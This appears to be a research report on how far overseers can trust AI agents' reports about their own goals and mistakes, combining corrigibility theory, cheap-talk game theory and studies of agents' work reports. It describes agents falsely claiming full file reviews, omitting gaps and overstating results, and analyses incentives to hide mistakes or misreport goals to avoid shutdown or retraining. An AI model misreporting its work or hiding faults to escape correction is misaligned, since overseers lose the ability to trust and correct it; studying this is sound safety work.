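# Trusting an agent's reports about its own goals and mistakes, and what that trust does to correction

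## What an agent reports about itself and why an overseer relies on it

Here, an agent is a person or system that acts on another's behalf, and a self-report is a statement it makes about its own actions, mistakes, goals or reasons. The overseer is whoever has the authority to correct the agent, which can mean stopping it, reversing its work, retraining it or changing its goals. Overseers seldom see all the work they are responsible for, so when they decide whether to correct an agent, their main evidence is often the account given by the agent whose work is in question.

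Programmers now hand whole tasks to coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands without step-by-step instruction, and return later to a written summary. Because programmers rarely follow each action, the summary becomes their main account of what changed, as Yang, He and colleagues observed in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). Agents that later continue the work also rely on these summaries, so a false statement can pass from one agent to the next. Of the 435 reports that Yang and colleagues examined, 37% contained at least one claim that the records of the work contradicted or failed to support.

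The example from here on is an invented case from housing. A city owns several thousand rented homes and has an AI agent that reads repair requests, contacts tenants for details and ranks the requests for the repair crews. The overseer is the head of the housing department. She can switch the agent off and have clerks rank by hand, undo a week's ranking, or have the developers retrain the agent. She could also read every request and ring every tenant herself, but then she would not need the agent.

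Real projects come close to this. *New AI tool could help councils flag risks in social housing* (Lepone, 2026) describes PRISM, which researchers at the University of Cambridge are developing with two local councils. It combines satellite data, housing records and information about residents' lives to identify the homes most likely to deteriorate and the tenants who would be hurt most.

A bad ranking can do serious harm. Under regulations explained in the UK government's guidance *Awaab's Law* (2025), social landlords in England must investigate a potential emergency hazard and make the home safe within 24 hours. For damp and mould that may pose a significant risk, they have ten working days to investigate and then five more to carry out safety work. The law is named after Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who died in 2020 after long exposure to mould in a home his parents had repeatedly complained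 about. If the city's agent files a mould complaint under "decoration", all these deadlines could pass without anyone acting on it, while the overseer reads that the week went well.

### Four kinds of claim

When an agent reports "I contacted all 40 tenants," it is making a claim about an action. An overseer can check that claim without relying on the report, by looking at phone and mail logs or by asking the tenants whether they heard from the agent.

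"I misfiled two requests" is a claim about a mistake, and the overseer can look up the two requests in a minute. But it also implies that the agent misfiled no others, and she would have to go through the whole week's files to confirm that.

When an agent says "I aim to reduce danger, not to close tickets", it is making a claim about its goal. Logs don't record goals, and on most days the two aims lead to the same ranking of jobs, since repairing a dangerous boiler also closes a ticket. The rankings differ only in certain cases, such as when a crew could close thirty trivial jobs in the three days that one dangerous job would take.

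When an agent reports, "I put damp above noise because of children's health", it makes a claim about why it chose that ranking, which may be true or false. It also weighs children's lungs against other tenants' sleep, and the city may weigh them differently. Because the ranking depends on values as well as facts, the overseer can believe the whole report and still have good grounds to change the ranking. The law limits these choices but doesn't settle all of them. *Awaab's Law* sets deadlines for dangerous damp and excludes noise from anti-social behaviour outside the building, but it does not determine which of two damp flats a crew should visit first, or whether a mild patch of damp should come before a noise complaint from a nurse who works nights.

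### Lies, omissions and honest errors

A report on any of these matters can fail because the agent lies, because it leaves something out, or because it is wrong without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted definition of lying, which is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it to be true. The housing agent lies if it writes "I contacted all 40 tenants" when it believes it reached only 28 and wants the overseer to believe it reached them all.

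An omission involves no statement, so it is not a lie on this definition, though some writers count any withholding of information with intent to deceive as lying. The agent that reports on 28 conversations and doesn't mention the other 12 tenants has omitted something. A true statement can also mislead. If asked whether it reached everyone, the agent might answer "I sent a message to every tenant on the list", which is accurate, and leave out that 12 messages bounced. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement made in order to mislead.

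An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes. For example, an agent might report that a call was answered because the phone system marked it that way when it reached voicemail. Conversely, if an agent believes it misfiled a request but says it didn't, it has lied even if the request was filed correctly. So when the overseer checks a report against the facts, she learns whether it was accurate, but only indirectly whether it was honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, measures the two separately. It scores honesty by comparing a model's statement with the model's belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth.

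This assumes that the model has a belief to measure. *The MASK Benchmark* cites growing evidence that AI models hold beliefs in a meaningful sense. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious. It says that researchers can sometimes determine what a system assesses as true by examining its internal workings, but that when they cannot, honesty has no operational definition.

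One way around the difficulty is to classify reports without reference to what the agent believes. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of files to review. When an agent had opened only some of the files, they sorted its report by whether it admitted the gap, left it out, or claimed to have read everything. They used the log of the agent's actions to find which files it had opened, then had another AI model compare that list with the report. Neither step required them to infer intent. Yang and colleagues add a distinction between claims that the records contradict and claims that go further than the records support. In one of their cases, a coding agent edited a database program and announced that the missing tables would now exist. It had made the edit, but the same errors came back when the user restarted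 the server. The agent found only when challenged that its routine discarded every command it was supposed to run. Nothing in the case shows that the agent disbelieved its announcement, but the user faced the same errors whether it did or not.

Such classifications suit claims about actions and mistakes, but they are of little use for a claim about a goal, such as "I aim to reduce danger", because there is no log to check it against.

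### Corrigibility

The standard term for an agent that accepts correction is "corrigible". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set at least these conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
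3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The definition therefore includes non-deception. An agent could be willing to stop the moment anyone asked, but use false reports to make sure nobody had a reason to ask. It would technically meet the first condition, but the overseer would have no control.

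Soares and colleagues also explain why they expect deception to be a problem. Suppose the housing agent aims to close tickets but learns that the city meant it to reduce danger. If the city finds out, it will change the agent's goal, and fewer tickets will get closed. That outcome is worse by the agent's current goal, so the agent has a reason to make the overseer believe it already has the goal she intended. A penalty for deception leaves that reason in place and gives the agent an incentive to look for ways to influence her beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover, such as sending her a weekly selection of true stories about dangerous homes made safe.

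The argument applies to an agent that maximises a single goal, and it shows only that the agent has an incentive to misreport that goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the same objection to the parallel argument that agents will resist being shut down. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so it may not resist shutdown even if resisting would serve one of them. For the same reason, an agent with an incentive to misreport a goal may still report it accurately.

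Later definitions of corrigibility differ in how they treat honesty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) extends corrigibility to helping keep developers and users informed and in control, which requires more than not lying. Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives no incentive to take actions that avoid proper goal updates or shutdown. This rules out an incentive to deceive an overseer to escape an update, but the definition does not mention deception, and an agent could meet it and still misreport for an unrelated reason. Thorstad sets non-deception aside to study shutdown alone. This report uses "corrigible" in the fuller sense of Soares and colleagues, to mean disposed to accept correction and not to deceive or obstruct those who carry it out.

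Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that the second condition says an agent must not "attempt" to deceive. The condition is therefore about intentions, and an honest error does not breach it. A perfectly corrigible housing agent may assure the overseer that nothing is wrong while mould complaints sink to the bottom of the queue, because it doesn't know this is happening.

### What a report of "no fault" is worth

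The overseer asks the agent whether anything has gone seriously wrong, and it answers "no fault". How much this should reassure her depends on the agent's missed-admission rate, m. Of the cases where the agent did something wrong, m is the share in which it fails to say so when asked. Lies, omissions and honest errors all count towards m.

Suppose that before she asks, she puts the chance of a serious fault at 10%, and that the agent never admits to a fault that does not exist. Imagine 1,000 cities in her position. In 900 there is no fault, and all 900 agents report none. In the other 100 there is a fault, and 100m of the agents nevertheless report none. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the share of "no fault" reports that conceal a fault:

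P(fault | "no fault") = 0.1m / (0.9 + 0.1m)

If m is 1, the agent never admits anything, so the result is 10% and she learns nothing from the report. If m is 0.5, the result is 5.3%, and if m is 0.05, it is 0.55%.

Whether 5.3% is low enough to let the agent carry on depends on the stakes. Let V be what the city gains by continuing rather than stopping when all is well, and L what it loses by continuing when there is a fault. If q is the chance of a fault, continuing is worth (1 − q)V − qL on average, and stopping is worth zero. The overseer should therefore stop the agent when

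q > V / (V + L)

Carey and Everitt use the same principle in their formal account of control. They call a human "vigilant" if she requests shutdown whenever letting the agent proceed is worth less in expectation than shutting it down, given what she knows at that point. Someone who knows nothing can still be vigilant by always requesting shutdown. Better information lets her be vigilant with fewer shutdown requests, and a believable self-report can give her that information.

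A child in a mouldy flat matters far more than a week of well-ordered repairs, so we set V = 1 and L = 50. The threshold is then 1/51, or 1.96%.

| Missed-admission rate m | Chance of a fault after "no fault" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Stop |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | Stop |
| 0.18 | 1.96% | Break-even |
| 0.05 | 0.55% | Continue |

Without a report, the overseer would stop the agent, because a 10% chance of a fault is well above her threshold. If the agent conceals or overlooks half its faults, she would still stop it after a report of no faults, even though that report nearly halves the risk. Such a report justifies letting the agent continue only if the share of faults it conceals or overlooks is below the break-even rate, (V/L) × (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance of a fault before the report. That rate is 18% here, but it would be only 4% if she had initially put the chance of a fault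 at one in three.

The calculation left out false admissions, which make confessions much less reliable but have little effect on reports of "no fault". If the agent with m = 0.05 also confessed to a fault in 10% of the cases where there was none, the chance of a fault after "no fault" would rise only from 0.55% to 0.61%. But barely half of its confessions would then be true, and each false one could cause a needless stop for the city.

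The threshold can also change while the agent's honesty stays the same. Carey and Everitt note that an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the city has dismissed the clerks who used to rank by hand, so stopping the agent now delays repairs, a loss of 4. Compared with stopping, continuing is now worth 5 when all is well and loses 46 when it is not. The threshold rises to 5/51, or 9.8%, so she should now let the agent with m = 0.5 keep running, though she should have stopped it before.

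All this assumes that the overseer knows m, and a clean report gives little help in estimating it. Across the 1,000 cities, agents with m = 0.5 would report "no fault" 950 times, and agents with m = 0.05 would do so 905 times. The more reliable agents would report more faults, 95 compared with 50, so an overseer who preferred the cleaner record would choose the less reliable agent.

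## What a claim can convey when nobody can check it

When the housing agent tells the overseer "my goals are yours", she has no log to check the claim against, and the agent gives up nothing by making it. Economists call such a message cheap talk. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) contrasts it with verifiable evidence, where the facts limit which messages a sender can send. The agent can type "my goals are yours" whatever its goals are, but barring forgery, it can attach records of 40 phone calls only if it made them.

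### Why faithful and opportunistic agents sound alike

Suppose the overseer doesn't know whether her agent is faithful or opportunistic. A faithful agent has the goals she wants it to have and reports truthfully, while an opportunistic agent reports truthfully only when this serves its own aims. If she asks about its goals, a faithful agent answers "my goals are yours" because that is true. An opportunistic agent gives the same answer because she might switch it off or retrain it if it said anything else. Game theorists call this pooling. Both types of agent send the same message, so the overseer can't use it to tell them apart.

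Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, gives the value of the message:

odds of faithful after = odds before × P(message | faithful) / P(message | opportunistic)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If both kinds of agent are certain to send the message, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so an overseer who was 70% confident that her agent was faithful is still 70% confident. The ratio is also 1 if each kind sends the message nine times in ten. If a faithful agent always sends it and an opportunistic one sends it nine times in ten, the ratio is 1.11, and her confidence rises only to 72%.

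More persuasive wording doesn't solve the problem. If the overseer began to trust agents that wrote long, thoughtful accounts of their values and switched off the rest, opportunistic agents would write such accounts too. Wolitzky gives this kind of game as an example in which talk fails. When the receiver has two options and the sender always wants the same one, messages carry no information in any equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, that neither side could improve on by changing only its own.

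She can learn a little more from the opposite claim, "my goals are not yours". In *Being honest with AIs*, a proposal published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, Lukas Finnveden considers a company that pays an AI system for claiming to have the wrong goals. Many systems might make the claim for the money, but he points out that the company can still conclude that the system isn't honest, equipped with the right goals and clear about them all at once.

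### How much an agent with slightly different aims can convey

An overseer often has more options than stopping the agent or letting it run, and the agent may share some of her aims. Its claims can then convey some information, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much.

In the housing case, let the overseer choose a, the share of the week's requests that the agent may rank without a clerk checking its work. The safe share is θ. The agent knows θ because it knows which requests it finds hard. This is its private information, meaning something that one party knows and the other cannot observe. The overseer knows only that θ is uniform on [0,1], so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She wants a to equal θ. The agent wants a to equal θ + b, because checks slow it down and it likes to close tickets. Each side's loss grows with the square of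 the distance from what it wants:

overseer's loss = (a − θ)²

agent's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The agent sends a message and the overseer then picks a. Neither can bind itself in advance.

If b = 0.1, the agent wants 0.1 more freedom than is safe. If the overseer believed exact figures, an agent for which 0.5 was safe would report 0.6 and get the freedom it wanted. If she subtracted 0.1 from every report, it would report 0.7 and get the same result. Whatever fixed amount she subtracts, the agent gains by adding 0.1 more than that, so exact figures cannot be credible in equilibrium.

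A vaguer report can be. Suppose the agent says only "below t" or "above t". After "below t" the overseer's best choice is the middle of that range, t/2, and after "above t" it is (1 + t)/2. For the agent to have no reason to misreport, an agent whose θ is exactly t must be indifferent between the two. It wants t + b, so t + b must lie halfway between her two choices:

t + b = (1/2) × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = (1 + 2t)/4

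t = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, t is 0.3. The agent can credibly say either "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the overseer grants 0.15 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. If 0.2 is safe, the agent would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "below 0.3". If 0.4 is safe, it would like 0.5, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "above 0.3".

A third range is impossible at this b. By the same reasoning about boundaries, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, so three ranges would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 for any positive x. When b reaches 1/4, t falls to zero and the lower range disappears. The agent can then convey nothing, and the overseer grants 0.5 whatever it says.

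| How much more the agent wants, b | Most ranges it can distinguish | Boundaries between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none |

An agent that wants too much freedom can be fairly precise when it says that little freedom is safe, because it has few reasons to say so falsely. When it says that a lot is safe, the overseer has to allow for exaggeration, so the claim leaves a wider range of possible safe levels.

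Vagueness hurts both sides. With b = 0.1, the overseer's average loss is 0.083 if she hears nothing and 0.031 if she hears which range θ is in. The agent's average loss falls too, from 0.093 to 0.041, and it would fall to 0.01 if the agent could bind itself to report θ exactly and she knew it. The agent's temptation to exaggerate therefore raises its own loss. The model also doesn't guarantee that the overseer learns even the range. In what economists call a babbling equilibrium, she ignores every message, so the agent has no reason to make its messages depend on θ, and she is therefore right to ignore them. Wolitzky notes that such an equilibrium always exists.

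The squared losses count too much freedom and too little as equally bad, which doesn't fit a city where a missed mould complaint can harm a child. An agent whose safe share is 0.31 truthfully says "above 0.3" and gets 0.65, the middle of that range and more than twice what is safe. An overseer who feared that outcome would grant less than 0.65, and the boundary at 0.3 would move.

Some agents may want as much freedom as possible, regardless of what is safe. In this model, such an agent can say nothing credible about a single quantity, but it may be able to make a credible comparison between two. Wolitzky cites an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller knows the quality of two goods and cares only about making a sale. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, the housing agent might credibly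 say that it is safer to leave boilers to it than damp. Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are, because even a slight preference for boilers might determine what the agent said.

### People and language models reveal more than the theory predicts

In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2006) had people play the game in a laboratory. As the model mainly predicts, senders conveyed less as the two sides' preferences moved apart, but their messages were consistently more informative than the theory allows.

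Language models go further in the same direction. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models in the sender's role, told them the state, the bias b and the payoffs, and collected 39,569 messages. They scored the messages from 0 (no information) to 1 (full revelation). At b = 0.12, the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18, but the models averaged 0.82, excluding one that often ignored the required format. The models usually stated the true value plus b instead of naming a range. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

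An overseer who knows b, the gap between the agent's aims and her own, can subtract it from the agent's report to recover the true value. But in practice overseers rarely know b, and without it they can't tell whether a report of 0.6 means the true value is 0.6 or 0.5.

The result is also weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. The receiver in this test was a statistical program that had learned from earlier messages how to undo the exaggeration. Against such a receiver, full revelation was the sender's best strategy. At b = 0.12, the sender's average loss was 0.014, compared with 0.050 for naming one of the two ranges. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness served the sender better. Some of them could probably send suitably vague messages. When told how many ranges the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct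 range in 84% to 99% of its messages, though it may have remembered a textbook formula rather than worked out the answer.

### When it pays to admit a mistake

A claim about a mistake differs from a claim about a goal because the overseer may later discover the truth about the mistake. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes in the theory of communication: cheap talk, where a sender can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but not lie. Reports of mistakes usually fall in between. The housing agent can hide a misfiled request, but the overseer might find out if the tenant rings to complain.

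Let c be what it costs the agent to admit a mistake, d the chance that the overseer detects the mistake if the agent hides it, and C the cost to the agent of being found out. An agent that weighs consequences compares the certain cost of admitting with the average cost of hiding, and admits only if

c ≤ d × C

Suppose an agent loses 2 points for admitting a mistake, because the overseer undoes a week's ranking, and 10 points if she discovers that it hid one, because she switches it off for good. If she detects one in ten hidden mistakes, hiding a mistake loses the agent 0.1 × 10 = 1 point on average, which is less than 2, so it keeps quiet. If she detects three in ten, hiding loses it 3 points on average, so it confesses. The two options are equal when she detects 2/10, or 20%, of hidden mistakes.

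Some mistakes are more likely to be detected than others. A hidden mistake is likely to come out if the tenant has a lawyer, but probably won't if the tenant speaks little English and never calls the office. If the penalty is 2 for admitting a mistake and 10 for being caught hiding one, the agent admits every mistake with a detection chance of at least 20% and hides the rest. The overseer then gets a steady flow of true confessions, mostly about mistakes she might well have found anyway, and hears nothing about the ones she relies on the agent to report. Spot checks of cases where mistakes are easy to detect would make the agent look more honest than it is.

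The overseer partly controls these numbers. In the case where she detects one mistake in ten, she could get a confession by doubling the detection chance to 0.2, doubling the penalty for being found out to 20, or halving the penalty for admitting to 1. But lowering the penalty for admitting also weakens the agent's reason to be careful. An agent that always chooses the smaller expected penalty faces either c or d × C for a mistake, whichever is lower, so if admitting carries no penalty, the agent loses nothing by making mistakes. She therefore wants admitting to carry some penalty, but less than the expected penalty for hiding.

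If she shuts the agent down for good after every admission, c rises to 10. The agent also loses 10 if it is found out, so it confesses only if 10 ≤ d × 10, which requires d = 1. It therefore hides every mistake that has any chance of staying hidden. Its missed-admission rate approaches 1, and its reports of "no fault" leave the risk at the original 10%, far above the 1.96% at which she should stop it. Her policy has made these reports worthless, so she has to stop the agent even when it reports no fault. She could restore some confessions by reserving a worse penalty for agents caught hiding their mistakes. For example, if she retrained only those agents, and having its goal changed would mean a loss of 40 for the agent, it would confess whenever d was at least 0.25.

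Stopping the agent can be the right response to a particular confession. Once it admits that it has buried mould complaints, the overseer knows there is a fault, and letting the agent continue could hurt someone. But if the agent foresees that she will stop it, it won't tell her. She can ease this conflict by protecting the tenants without punishing the agent. She pauses it for an afternoon, has clerks sort the week's requests, finds the cause of the fault and switches the agent back on. The tenants are as safe as they would be after a permanent shutdown, and the agent loses much less by confessing.

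### Where trained AI systems may not fit

The condition describes an agent that weighs consequences, which a language model may not do when it writes a report. Its training may have given it a habit of admitting faults even when silence would benefit it, or of hiding them even when nobody would mind. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of making lying models honest. The most effective were further training on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty. Neither method has to change an overseer's chance of catching a lie or her response to catching one.

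The model could represent such a habit as a penalty k for lying, detected or not. The agent would then admit a mistake if c ≤ d × C + k. With c = 2, C = 10 and d = 0.1, a k of 1 would be enough. But nobody can read k off a trained model, and it may vary with the wording of the question.

Training can also produce the predicted behaviour without the model comparing the consequences of confessing and hiding. If developers penalise every confession they see and miss most hidden faults, they are training the model to hide faults. They can encourage admissions the same way, by rewarding them directly.

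There are simpler mismatches too. An agent can't admit a mistake it hasn't noticed. It responds to its own estimate of the chance of detection, which may be far from the real chance. And it is unclear how much of a penalty shutdown is for a system that may not care whether it keeps running.

### Whether the agent believes the overseer

A promise of leniency works only if the agent believes it. Suppose the overseer promises to respond to confessions with a pause, which costs the agent 2, and the agent thinks she will keep her word with probability p. Otherwise she will shut it down, which costs 10. With a detection chance of 0.3, hiding costs 3, so the agent confesses only if

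2p + 10(1 − p) ≤ 3

This requires p to be at least 0.875. If the agent is only 80% sure she will keep her promise, it expects to lose 3.6 by confessing and stays silent, even if she is sincere. With a detection chance of 0.1, the agent would stay silent however much it trusted her, because it would lose more from the pause she promises than it expects to lose by hiding.

The overseer's promise of leniency is also cheap talk. An overseer who means to keep it and one who only wants a confession would both make it, so the likelihood ratio is again 1. AI systems have further reasons to doubt such a promise. Finnveden points out that people control what these systems remember and perceive, and already test them on all kinds of made-up scenarios. A system offered leniency could reasonably suspect another test.

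Finnveden proposes three ways for AI companies to become more believable. They could stop deceiving AI systems about deals, both by not lying in real negotiations, such as an offer of payment for revealing wrong goals, and by not staging fake negotiations as experiments. They could choose a string of text, an "honesty string", and never lie to a system in any context where they have shown it that string. And they could compensate systems that are harmed as a result of helping people, especially if someone deceived those systems. In the condition for admitting a mistake, compensation lowers c, while the other two proposals aim to raise p.

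The research group Forethought, in *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, turned these ideas into rules that a company could adopt. Only designated administrators could use the honesty tags, the company would filter the tags out of users' messages, and a compliance officer would review every recorded use each quarter and publish a report. The draft allows false statements between the tags only in the text used for a model's initial training and in tests of models that the company has taught not to trust the tags. The company would also keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it deploys, so that it could compensate them later. The draft states that the company intends to provide compensation but cannot yet make firm commitments.

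A model can read a company's written policy and still not know whether to believe it. Forethought concedes that the policy works only if the model believes the company has really adopted it, and notes that no law protects AI systems from fraud. A company that broke its word would face embarrassment, and perhaps complaints from its own staff, but the model could not take it to court. This is a serious weakness in the cases that matter most, where the company would gain a lot by breaking its promise.

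Some writers therefore want promises that courts can enforce. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue, as companies can. They expect these rights to reduce the risk of conflict between people and AI. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that a bare right not to be turned off would not help, because a dangerous system would not find it credible. An AI system also might not trust human courts to rule against humans. To avoid this, *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests that the company sign a contract with selected people, who can already sue and who promise the system to act on its behalf. The system would then have to trust those people instead of the company, and it could not enforce their promise either.

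*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats the lack of credible promises as a major obstacle, but one that is easier to overcome than earlier writers thought. Finnveden's hope rests largely on evidence that would be hard to fake. If companies make public commitments, people will discuss them online, and those discussions will end up in future models' training data. The data may also include accounts of how developers behaved. Finnveden cites an experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to hide a harmful behaviour, in which the researchers did not keep their offer even when the model confessed. In a later experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal for revealing that it disagreed with its training. He kept the main commitments, although the prompt contained false statements about the setting. If a model based its estimate of p on such cases, at the costs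 used above it would stop confessing once developers broke more than one promise in eight.

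## How accurately AI agents report their own mistakes

How far the overseer can rely on a report of "no fault" depends on what share of its mistakes the agent fails to admit. For AI agents, the closest measurement of that share comes from Smyth and colleagues, who asked agents to review sets of files and explain how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4% ended with a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. Across models, this percentage ranged from 59% to 96%.

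### Reviews that skip files

Three of the test's five tasks involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a server setup (100 files) and a decision on whether a payments program is ready for release (221 files). In the other two, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs or turns 519 documents from a software team's backlog into a work plan. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models ran in their developers' own command-line programs, much as customers use them. Every task fit within these models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so the size of the tasks doesn't explain why they skipped files.

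Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the agent's tools had shown it at least one line that appeared in no other file. This test is lenient. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs, and its review counted as complete because it had seen at least one line of each, although it had seen only 57% of the lines overall.

Claude Opus 4.8 compared each report with the list of files the agent had opened. It recorded a false claim only if the report explicitly stated, with no qualification anywhere in it, that the agent had read files in full when the agent had never opened at least one of them. It recorded an admission if the report disclosed that the review was incomplete, and an omission if the report did neither.

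Claude Sonnet 5 made the most extreme false claim among the published examples. It opened one proof out of 240 and reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra misled by omission when it wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments program. It had compiled them all, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent, and it had opened only 136. The housing agent's remark about messaging every tenant misleads in the same way. Claude Opus 5 gave an exemplary admission in one run on the proofs, saying that it had read 74 line by line and calling the 113 unread proofs in one folder the main gap in its report.

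| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
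| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Counting omissions as well as false claims changes how the models compare. On false claims alone, Grok-4.6 would rank as by far the most honest of the twelve, although it failed to disclose the gap in three quarters of its incomplete runs.

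Smyth and colleagues had the judge label each incomplete run eight times, and 91% of the runs got the same label every time. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report contained a false claim or merely failed to mention the gap, so the overall 80.4% varies less across repeated labeling than the split between those two categories. Because the same model did all the judging, its consistency doesn't show that the labels were right.

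If 80.4% is treated as a missed-admission rate, it is far above the 18% at which the housing overseer would break even by letting her agent continue. Even the best model's 59% is more than three times the break-even rate. But she can't apply these figures directly to her own agent. A skipped file is not the same as a serious fault, and an agent may have good reason to search a large collection rather than read it all. Smyth and colleagues also made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against generalising the rates to all agent work.

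The gaps affected the quality of the reviews. Each task contained between one and four planted defects, such as a program that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, partly because many admissions came from the proof task, where the errors were hard to spot. However, readers of those reviews knew that something might be missing.

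### Fewer gaps, and fewer of them admitted

In a second experiment, six of the models did the same tasks under two conditions. The agent either had to do all the work itself or had to give substantial parts of it to subagents, which are other AI agents that it starts and directs. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%.

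The missed-admission rate rose with subagents, but a report that mentioned no gap was more likely to be accurate. If no agent that opened every file reported a gap by mistake, then 534 reports by agents working alone mentioned no gap, and 276 of these (52%) should have mentioned one. With subagents, the figure was 183 of 588 (31%). Subagents made gaps less common, and this outweighed the rise in the missed-admission rate.

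So the housing overseer can't use m alone to decide which of two agents to believe. An agent that admits few of its mistakes may still give the more reliable "no fault" report if it makes far fewer mistakes than the other agent.

### Errors in reports of ordinary work

Yang and colleagues studied agents' reports from everyday programming using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents in public projects whose developers had agreed to logging. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one work report from each where they could, and had 435 after removing unsuitable ones. One author compared every report with the conversation and commands that came before it, and another verified the result. They found that 62 reports contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more, so 37% contained at least one. That figure may be too low, because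 they did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test, and they left claims undecided when the records couldn't settle them.

This figure is lower than the 80% from the file reviews largely because it is a share of all reports, including those by agents with nothing to admit. Calculated the same way, the figure for the file reviews is 55% (622 misleading reports in 1,140 runs). The remaining difference could come from the harder tasks, the different models or the different scoring.

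To learn what kinds of false claim agents make, Yang and colleagues separately collected cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had then conceded the point. They classified 339 claims. In 69%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Another 13% misstated an action, a number or the result of a check, 12% gave an unsupported or wrong technical explanation, and 8% credited work or evidence to the wrong thing. (Some claims fell into more than one group.)

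Many of these reports described real work. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so it hadn't done what the user asked. Another agent announced that a new fix was "deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version. In both cases, the successful checks made the report look well supported, although they hadn't tested the agent's claim.

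A report can also be wrong when the task has succeeded. One agent created four to-do files, then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The right number was 10. The files were correct, so the agent would have passed a test that scored only the work. The user noticed the odd total, and the agent recounted and corrected the project's status file.

The housing agent could similarly rank every request correctly but report the wrong number of damp complaints. No tenant would lose anything that week, but the overseer might use the number to decide how many damp specialists to hire for the winter. If she judged the agent's reports by how well the repairs went, she would never find the error.

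After challenging a false report, users needed an average of 4.3 more turns to deal with the problem, and the agents' recorded activity averaged 12.7 minutes. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes. These cases can't show how often agents concede when challenged, because Yang and colleagues selected only cases in which the agent had conceded. The sample also leaves out false claims that no user noticed.

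Much of the checking could be automated. Yang and colleagues built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra a report, the earlier records, and guidance based on the error patterns they had found. It flagged 87% of the claims that the annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of the claims it flagged matched their judgement. With only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%. The detector and the annotators may share some errors, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so the true performance could be worse.

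### What users complain about

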